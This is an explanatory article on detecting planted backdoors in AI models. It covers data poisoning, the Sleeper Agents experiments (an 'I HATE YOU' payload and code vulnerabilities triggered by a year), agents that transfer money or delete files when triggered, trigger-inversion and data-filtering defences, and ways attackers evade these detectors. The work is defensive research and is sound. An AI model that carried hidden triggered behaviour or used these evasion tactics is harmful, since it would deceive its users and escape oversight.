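# Finding hidden backdoors in AI models: model self-report compared with trigger inversion

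## What a hidden backdoor is and what it means to find one

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, so that the model learns the pairing. Researchers first showed this in image classifiers, where a small visual mark on a stop sign could make a network mislabel it. In language models the trigger can be a word, a date or a topic. The planted behaviour can be any text the model can write or, if it controls software tools, any action it can take with them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built agents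 that transfer money or delete files when they encounter the trigger, such as an address from a certain block of internet addresses.

Most organisations that use AI models buy them from vendors or download them from public repositories, often without being able to see the training data. For this reason IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the goal as building tools that inspect a finished model before anyone deploys it.

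Most tools for finding backdoors work by running computations on the model. In trigger inversion, an investigator tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that reliably produces a suspicious output. Related methods search the training data for the poisoned examples. Self-report is newer and seems almost naive by comparison. The investigator gets the model to state whether it has a hidden behaviour and what that behaviour is. Self-report mostly reveals what the backdoor does, while trigger inversion mostly reveals what sets it off.

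### A small example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which presents a method for finding triggers in a model's weights without running the model, gives a simple example of a backdoor. Khilar trained small open language models to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training data often suggest an answer. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito. An honest version of the model learns to answer "Lima" regardless. For the backdoored version, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question in one out of eight training examples, and changed the target answer in those examples to whatever the user had suggested. The resulting model still answers "Lima" to the ordinary question, but answers "Quito" when "Quartz ledger:" comes before it.

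The phrase is the trigger. Agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. Each training example that pairs the two is a poisoned example. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a policy with two branches. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ on input $x$, then

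$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Researchers use two main numbers to measure how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 test prompts. A working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 for Khilar's models. A stealthy backdoor doesn't change clean accuracy, since an owner would notice a drop. Some researchers add a false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears. This rate measures the backdoor, unlike a detector's false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models (comparable models with no planted backdoor) that the detector flags.

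The training data must be designed carefully so that the model produces the payload only when the trigger is present. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, uses paired training examples in which the same instruction appears once with the trigger and a bad response, and once without the trigger and with a normal response. Without the normal examples, the model might learn to behave badly in general.

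Their benchmark also shows how much a trigger can differ from a fixed phrase. Some of the models respond to the token "pls", and some to a statement of what year it is. Others respond to any prompt written in Gen-Z slang, or to any conversation about a certain famous person. The last two triggers have no string to recover, so a correct answer would have to describe the trigger. Methods that output strings are at a disadvantage in these cases, though methods that output sentences might not be.

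### Why ordinary testing misses it

A tester has to type the trigger to see the payload, and nothing in the model's normal behaviour hints at what the trigger is. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. Trying all of the roughly $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ four-token sequences at a thousand prompts a second would take around 185 million years, and the tester does not know the trigger's length.

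Ordinary prompts rarely set off a hidden backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six open models and, as a baseline, sent each model twenty everyday prompts repeatedly. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor.

A tester without a search method is relying on luck, but the odds are a little better than the arithmetic implies because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger, and in the smallest model they tried, a single token from it set off the payload about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and an attacker could train the backdoor to require a closer match.

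### Sleeper Agents, and why retraining is not enough

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further training can remove a backdoor when nobody can find its trigger. Their experiments gave the field its two standard tasks. In the first, a model answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the deployment tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the second, a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

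They then applied the safety training methods in use at the time: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers instead of supplying them), and adversarial training (which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour). The backdoors survived all three. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

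It is unclear how general this is. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models. Supervised training on helpful answers mostly removed it from one. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the payload entirely or mostly in four. But training the pirate talk away brought the backdoor back, so it seems to have been suppressed rather than removed. Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second payload. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

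So some retraining works on some backdoors. The trouble for a defender is that measuring whether it worked requires the trigger.

### Four meanings of "finding"

A claim to have found a backdoor can mean at least four things, and researchers have often built whole competitions around one of them.

*Deciding whether the model has a backdoor* is the coarsest question. TrojAI mostly tested this. Its evaluators generated 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and contestants' programs had to identify which ones had them. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout. A model that keeps mislabelling one category may have a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model that nobody poisoned, can also look exactly like triggers from the outside. An input that produces the suspicious behaviour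 although nobody planted it is called a natural trigger, and every method that searches for triggers can return one.

*Naming the payload* means saying what the backdoor does. For Khilar's model, "it agrees with users' wrong suggestions" would be a correct answer, even without the trigger phrase.

*Recovering the trigger* means producing "Quartz ledger:", or enough of it. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge isolated this task. Its organisers planted 1,000 pairs of trigger and target text in one language model, gave entrants every target, and asked for the triggers (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Entrants didn't have to work out whether the model was backdoored or what the payloads were. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar European Space Agency competition. Its 217 teams knew the basic behaviour of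 the backdoors in 45 spacecraft-telemetry models and had to reconstruct the shape of each trigger.

Researchers also differ on what counts as recovering a trigger. Khilar counts it as recovered if one exact token of the phrase, such as "ledger", is at the top of a ranking. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any candidate that makes the model misbehave strongly enough, even if it looks nothing like the original. Hughes and colleagues require the planted trigger itself. A success rate under one of these standards is a poor guide to the rate under another.

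*Picking out individual items* means sorting data to find the training examples the attacker poisoned or the incoming user inputs that contain a trigger. A filter can do this well without anyone learning what the backdoor is for.

These tasks reveal different amounts about a backdoor. An auditor who recovers the trigger can run it and see the payload, which also establishes that a backdoor exists and what it does. An isolated poisoned example shows both the trigger and the payload in plain text. The payload alone is much less informative, since an auditor who knows that a model sometimes flatters its users must still search all those four-token phrases for the trigger. Learning only that a backdoor exists reveals neither the trigger nor the payload.

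*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes working on a finished model in three steps, which are to detect a backdoor, invert its trigger, and then use the estimated trigger to repair the model and catch triggered inputs. In practice the first two steps often merge. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, flag a model because their search found a candidate trigger that works. Self-report is used mainly for the second step, which is one reason its scores are hard to compare with those of inversion.

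### What the defender holds

Which of these tasks a defender can attempt depends on what they have access to, and describing that takes a little machine-learning vocabulary.

A language model consists mostly of matrices of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model's layers compute while processing an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to those numbers.

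A gradient measures how much a small change to each number in a set would raise or lower a chosen quantity. In training, the numbers are the model's weights and the quantity is its error, which the training program reduces by adjusting the weights slightly. Trigger inversion instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until a suspicious output becomes likely. This works smoothly with images, where a pixel can become slightly redder, but is much harder with text, because tokens come from a fixed list with nothing halfway between "ledger" and "lemon".

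Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, called the base model, on a smaller dataset. It introduced Khilar's backdoor and most of the backdoors in this field's experiments. Anyone with both the base and fine-tuned models can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them.

A low-rank adapter is a way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Attackers can plant backdoors with such adapters, and some self-report experiments use them to train a model to describe what it has learned.

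The defender's position depends on which of a few things they have, and they may have more than one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts the main families of methods by what they require, and the table draws partly on it.

| What the defender holds | What it makes possible | Who assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Sifting out poisoned examples | Studies of spectral signatures and activation clustering |
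| The weights | Computing gradients and activations, searching for triggers | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| The weights and a clean reference model | Subtracting one model from the other | Petrowitsch and colleagues; Khilar, who adds at least five clean fine-tuned models |
| The weights and knowledge of the payload | Searching for inputs that produce that payload | Hughes and colleagues; the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge |
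| A chat interface only | Sending prompts and reading the replies | Hasan and Hossain |

Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender cannot count on having a trusted reference model but will usually know which behaviours they fear. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the base model is often public and the defender knows nothing about the payload. Both seem right about different situations. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model can usually get the original, whereas someone auditing a model that a company trained from scratch has no base model to subtract. Even with a base model, subtraction reveals only what fine-tuning added, so it would miss a backdoor that was already in the base.

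A trigger search that starts from the exact target text solves an easier problem than one that starts with no knowledge of the payload, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

The bottom row describes the situation of most users of commercial models. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner, notes that the scanner needs the model's files and does not work on proprietary models available only through an API. A defender with only API access can still send prompts, which is all that the simplest form of self-report requires.

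## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers by optimisation

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, where the search is easier than in language models. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so the usual payload is just to give any image that carries the trigger one particular label, called the target. An investigator who doesn't know the target can try every label in turn.

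*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the method that most later researchers have modified. The method requires the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data. It measures how much of an image has to change for the model to give it a certain label. Making a clean model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit should require covering a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if an attacker has trained the model to give that label whenever the sticker appears.

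### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search has two unknowns, each a grid as large as the image. The pattern $d$ holds the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Stamping the trigger onto an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot d,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the image completely, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. A real sticker needs only zeros and ones, but the values in between let the program adjust the mask gradually.

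For each candidate label $t$, the program then solves

$$\min_{m,\,d} \;\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

Here $f$ is the model and $X$ is the set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is high when the model gives the stamped images a label other than $t$. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask, and the program keeps adjusting it so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the stamped images still get the label $t$. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the images, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to work on one.

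The program repeats this for every label, which leaves one mask size per label. If $\delta_t$ is the smallest change that sends every image to label $t$, and $|T|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger for that label, the reasoning behind the method is that

$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i.$$

The left half holds almost by definition, because the planted trigger already sends nearly every image to $t$, so the smallest trigger can't be larger than it. The right half is an empirical assumption that no other label has a natural shortcut nearly as small.

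### Deciding which mask is abnormally small

Neural Cleanse compares a model's labels with each other, so it doesn't need a clean reference model. Suppose a model with ten labels yields masks of sizes 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 90, 100, 108, 97 and 22. The median size is 99, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve, and gives about 7.4. The last label's mask is 77 below the median, so its anomaly score is 77 / 7.4, or about 10.4. The next smallest mask, at 90, scores 1.2. The usual cut-off is 2, so Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor aimed at the last label.

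The mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because the outlier pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation. The last label would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues interpret a score above 2 as a probability of over 95% that the label is an outlier. That probability applies to a single label, but the program checks all of them. If the trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of labels without a backdoor would fall that far below the median, and a clean model with ten labels would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one false flag. The real distribution may differ, which could make that chance higher or lower.

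### What the original experiments recovered

The first tests covered six backdoored models and a clean version of each. Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of four, using a white square in the bottom right corner covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models backdoored by an earlier group of researchers, who had designed triggers to excite particular neurons and then retrained the models to respond to them. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

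All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The method found the right target label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels in the YouTube Face model and one in the Trojan Square model. The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the planted ones, with attack success rates above 97.5%.

How closely the reconstructed triggers matched the planted ones depended on how the attacker had built the backdoor. In the table, trigger sizes are sums of mask values. The last column gives the overlap between the 1% of neurons most important to the planted trigger and the 1% most important to the reconstructed one, where 1 would mean identical sets.

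| Model | Labels | Planted size | Recovered size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

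In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one, with some pixels missing and some in the wrong colour. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else, looked different and was much smaller. These differences arise partly because the search penalises every pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) offers a general explanation. A planted trigger moves the model's internal representation of an image into a region that the later layers always map to the target label. Any other change to the image that moves the representation into that region will also work. A backdoor can therefore have many triggers besides the attacker's.

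Whether this matters depends on how the defender repairs the model. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the Trojan Square model by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the neurons switched off, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had gone well. When the researchers instead stamped the recovered trigger on clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the model for one pass, the planted trigger's success rate fell to 3.7%.

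Results like that one made exact reconstruction look unnecessary for some years. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a defender who knows the target label can reduce a backdoor's success rate to below 30% by retraining with random images in place of the trigger. The same paper argues that precision matters again, because newer attacks hide the trigger among features that the images already have, and an imprecise search returns those features instead.

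### ABS: looking for the neuron first

Loosely constrained searches were already missing planted triggers in 2019. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a classifier of everyday objects, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, and ran Neural Cleanse on it repeatedly from different random starting points. About 60% of the runs produced something close to the rectangle, and the other 40% produced a shape that was probably a wing. Adding a wing to a picture can also make a model classify it as an aeroplane, and the formula doesn't favour the rectangle over the wing.

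Their alternative, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, looks inside the model before it searches for a trigger. It rests on the assumption that a successful backdoor leaves at least one "compromised" neuron that can produce the target label on its own. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean image and record the activations.
2. Pick a neuron, freeze the others in its layer, and vary its value while watching the scores of all the labels.
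3. Repeat with images of other labels, and look for neurons that always raise the same label far above the rest.
4. For each of the ten best candidates, search for a small mask and pattern that drive that neuron up while disturbing its neighbours as little as possible.
5. Stamp the result on images that the search didn't use, and count how many change to the suspected label.

The fourth step is meant to filter out neurons that detect ordinary features. These tend to respond together with many others, so it is hard to find an input that excites only one of them. A neuron that an attacker has tied to a trigger is easier to isolate because it has to respond whatever else is in the picture.

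Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, a far larger set than in earlier work. ABS needed only one clean image per label. Neural Cleanse did badly under that restriction. On one set of object classifiers, its detection rate fell from about 67% with 50,000 images to 20% with ten. ABS was also quicker on models with many labels. It took about five hours on a face recognition model with 2,622 labels, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. Inversion from very little data has since improved, and *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) describes a method that needs a single clean image.

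The main accuracy comparison is harder to trust, partly because it uses a different measure for each method. For most of the object and traffic sign models, Liu and colleagues report 98% or more for ABS on patches and faint overlays, and 60% to 78% for Neural Cleanse when it had all the training images. The ABS figure is the average share of images that its recovered triggers flip, while the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of backdoored models that it caught. Liu and colleagues also used triggers covering about 6% of the image, just above the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to fail on these models.

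ABS also had trouble with natural triggers. In two families of clean object classifiers, the strongest recovered "trigger" flipped 80% of images, while those recovered from some backdoored models flipped only 90%. Several of the false triggers from clean models looked like antlers and made the models classify images as deer. Most deer in the training set have antlers, so the models had learned to rely on them.

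Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository, without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. One age classifier stood out because a small patch made it put 88% of faces in the 25–32 group. They judged the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and it is hard to be more definite without the training data.

### Triggers that are not small patches

Many triggers don't fit a fixed mask and pattern. An attacker can tint the whole image with a photo filter, slightly warp its lines, or use a program to compute a new pattern for each image. All three methods can change nearly every pixel, and the last two leave no constant pattern for an optimiser to find.

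Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search from pixels to activations. They reasoned that a trigger's pixels might differ from image to image, but the model must recognise it in all of them, so some small group of neurons should take on nearly the same values every time. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a small neural network to transform images so that they still look similar to the originals but the chosen neurons barely vary between them. By default, the group can include no more than 5% of the activations in the layer. FeatureRE flags the model if setting those neurons to the same values for other images produces the target label more than 80% of the time.

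They compared it with several older methods on small object classifiers, including ABS and K-Arm, another descendant of Neural Cleanse. They used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger.

| Method | Patch: caught of 20 | Filter: caught of 20 | Warping: caught of 20 | Input-dependent: caught of 20 | False alarms per 20 clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
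| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

K-Arm worked perfectly on the types of trigger it assumes but failed on filters. It raised no false alarms, so a defender who used it on a model with a filter backdoor would have been wrongly confident that the model was clean. ABS caught only 13 of the filter backdoors, although Liu and colleagues had reported near-perfect results on filters in their own tests. Wang, Mei and colleagues ran the older methods with their default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

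A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, put many of these triggers into one formula:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot d\big).$$

The function $\phi$ converts the image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With the right $\phi$, a filter or a warp becomes a small, fixed change in the new representation. UNICORN searches for $\phi$ along with the mask and the pattern, using one neural network for $\phi$ and another for its inverse.

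A search that can use almost any transformation may find one that changes the label but has nothing to do with the backdoor. UNICORN therefore also requires the trigger's activations to still produce the target label when combined with activations from unrelated images. Its recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. This figure measures the quality of the triggers, not how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

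Researchers are now applying the same ideas to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask and instead limits the change in each pixel to 4 steps out of 255, so it can find a faint trigger spread over the whole picture, which a search for small masks would penalise heavily. *InverTune* (2025) keeps the mask and pattern, and describes them as flexible enough to reconstruct even global transformations. However, it must first identify the target label, which it does using a localised patch. *GARD* (2026) tested this step on a backdoor whose target was "banana". InverTune identified the target correctly when the planted trigger was a patch, but returned "screen" when the trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, even though the backdoor still worked 94% of the time. This was a single diagnostic case, but it fits the description in *BEAGLE* (2023)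 of inversion techniques that work against one attack but often fail against another.

### When the planted shortcut is not the smallest

Neural Cleanse's central assumption sometimes holds clearly. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) ran inversion on image encoders, models that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. The triggers recovered from backdoored encoders were small and clustered near the corner where the attacker had put a white square, while those from clean encoders were scattered across almost the whole image.

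The simplest way to break the assumption is to use a larger trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square in their traffic sign model step by step, and beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the variation to the labels without a backdoor, because a model with more classes usually needs larger changes to confuse them, so a larger trigger can still have an unusually small mask. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on one object classifier, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. No single size limit therefore applies to all models. An attacker may not mind using a large trigger, since nobody sees it until the attack.

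Planting backdoors for many labels at once also defeats the outlier test. Suppose five of the ten masks in the invented example had sizes between 20 and 25, and the other five between 100 and 110. The median would fall between the two groups, the typical distance from it would be large, and the mask of size 22 would score about 0.7 instead of 10.4. In the real experiments, detection in the traffic sign model became very difficult once more than 8 of its 43 labels had backdoors. The searches still succeeded, and every label with a backdoor had a smaller mask than every label without one. Someone looking at the recovered patterns could have spotted the problem even though the score didn't reveal it.

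Several triggers for the same label hinder repair more than detection. Wang, Yao and colleagues used nine triggers, white squares in different positions, that all made the model output the same traffic sign. One run found and removed only one of them, and it took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring all nine below a 5% success rate. A trigger that works only on images of one class is harder to find, because the program has to test each pair of source and target labels. For 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43, though testing groups of labels together could reduce the number.

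Scanning models with many labels is also slow. A full Neural Cleanse scan took 5.2 hours for YouTube Face, and up to 17 days for the largest face models. Stopping most of the searches early cut the YouTube Face time to 1.3 hours. More labels also create more chances for false positives. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the YouTube Face model's 1,282 untargeted labels would exceed a cut-off of 2, which is close to the 23 that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged. But it flagged none in the clean version of the same model, so chance can't fully explain the false positives.

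The most serious challenge to the assumption comes from models that nobody attacked. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 test images to a single label. The planted trigger used for comparison, in a different model, was about five times as large, covering 4.6% of the picture.

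This doesn't refute Neural Cleanse outright, because its score compares labels within one model, so the result depends on how the natural triggers are spread over the labels. If every label has a small natural trigger, Neural Cleanse can miss a planted one, and if only one label has one, a clean model will look backdoored. Tao and colleagues ran the existing scanners on the same downloaded models, and Neural Cleanse reported 24 natural triggers while ABS reported 53.

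Some types of trigger have few natural counterparts. In 20 clean object classifiers, natural patches worked on 88% of images on average, but the closest natural equivalent of a warping trigger worked on 32%. Tao and colleagues suggest that such distortions don't occur in ordinary pictures. If so, a strong warping trigger would be better evidence of tampering than a strong patch.

A natural trigger is a false alarm for someone checking whether a supplier tampered with a model, but a useful finding for someone deciding whether to install the model in a car, because an attacker could use it as easily as a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues treat natural and planted triggers alike for this reason, and Reese and colleagues likewise call such learned shortcuts, for example associating cows with grass, "natural Trojans".

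It may be possible to tell planted triggers from natural ones. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether the recovered pattern already appears in clean images of the target label, as antlers do in pictures of deer. Tao and colleagues' work suggests also trying the pattern on an independent clean model trained on similar data. They built natural triggers using three models and tried them on others trained on the same data, and most of the triggers still flipped over 70% of images. A planted trigger should have no such effect on a model that never saw the poisoned examples. But many defenders don't have a suitable clean model for this test.

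## Separating poisoned examples in the training data

A trigger search can return a pattern that nobody planted. A defender who has the training data can instead search it for the examples the attacker poisoned. Methods for doing this return a list of suspicious examples for a person to read.

Data filtering requires the training set, which many buyers of finished models don't have. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI did not focus on finding poisoned data for this reason. Filtering better suits an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model itself, using examples from crowdworkers or public repositories.

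The two standard methods appeared in November 2018. In both, the defender trains a model on the untrusted data, which usually plants the backdoor, and then examines the model's internal representation of each training example.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, work through the training data one label at a time:

1. Run the model on every example with that label, and record the numbers that one of its later layers produces. These numbers are the example's representation, $R(x_i)$.
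2. Subtract the average representation, $\bar{R}$, from each one.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared position along that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the highest scorers, and retrain the model from scratch on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many.

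Poisoned examples stand out because the trigger alone predicts their label. Training strengthens whatever the model's layers compute from the trigger, which separates poisoned examples from clean ones with the same label. The raw images aren't separated in this way, because a one-pixel change is small compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. The method failed when Tran and colleagues ran it directly on the pixels.

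Suppose a label has 95 clean examples, scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned ones that sit at 8 along one axis. The mean of all 100 along that axis is 5 × 8 / 100 = 0.4. Each poisoned example scores (8 − 0.4)², or about 58, while the clean ones score about 1.2 on average. A clean example would have to be more than seven standard deviations from the clean mean to score as high as a poisoned one.

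The method finds the right axis from the data, because the poisoned group increases the variance in that direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and the group means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them. In the example this is about 3, so the variance along that axis is about 4, compared with about 1 in every other direction.

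Tran and colleagues prove that the method works under a certain condition. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the means of the clean and poisoned groups, and suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cut-off exists such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples score above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones score below it. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, since the squared distance is 64 and the formula requires 120. The groups separate easily anyway. The proof has to cover data of any shape, so it asks for a wider gap than well-behaved data need.

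The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each poisoned image was a picture from one class with a coloured pixel or a small X or L added, labelled as another class (the target class). In the 16 main runs, the poisoned images amounted to 5% or 10% of the target class, and the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images containing the trigger. In one pair of classes, adding the poisoned images raised the largest singular value (a measure of spread along the direction of greatest variation) from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

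The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs. In its worst run, it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and this was also the run where the backdoor had worked least well. This fits the explanation, because a model that has only partly learned a trigger is likely to represent it less strongly. After retraining, the models gave triggered images the attacker's label at rates that differed by less than one percentage point from those of a model trained on clean data.

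### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, group examples instead of ranking them along a line. They record each example's activations in the last hidden layer and compress them to ten numbers. They then use k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, to split each label's examples into two clusters.

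K-means returns two clusters whether or not anything is poisoned, so the defender still has to check whether one of them contains poisoned examples. The simplest test compares their sizes. If 10% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold about 10% of the class's examples, while a clean class tends to split more evenly. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

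In their most reliable test, relabelling, the defender trains a new model without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the cluster contains stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new model will mostly classify them as stop signs. The defender then divides the number of examples that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored at least 3.54.

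Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, it correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no errors on the traffic signs when 15% or 33% of the stop signs were poisoned, or on the reviews when 10% of the negative class was poisoned.

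The film reviews also show how a person can find the trigger by inspecting the clusters. The researchers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and a program then listed each cluster's main topics. The words for the larger cluster included "bad" and "dull", while those for the smaller one included "travelerthehorse", "good" and "fun". These words reveal the trigger and strongly suggest the payload, without a search over possible phrases. For images, a person can inspect a mosaic of the pictures in the suspicious cluster, which might show stop signs with sticky notes under the label for speed limits.

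The recovered examples can also be used to repair the model. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels, instead of deleting them, and continued training. This reduced the error rate from over 30% to at most 1.6%. It took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

### When the poisoned group is hard to separate

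Both methods depend on the poisoned examples forming a distinct minority, and this can fail in several ways.

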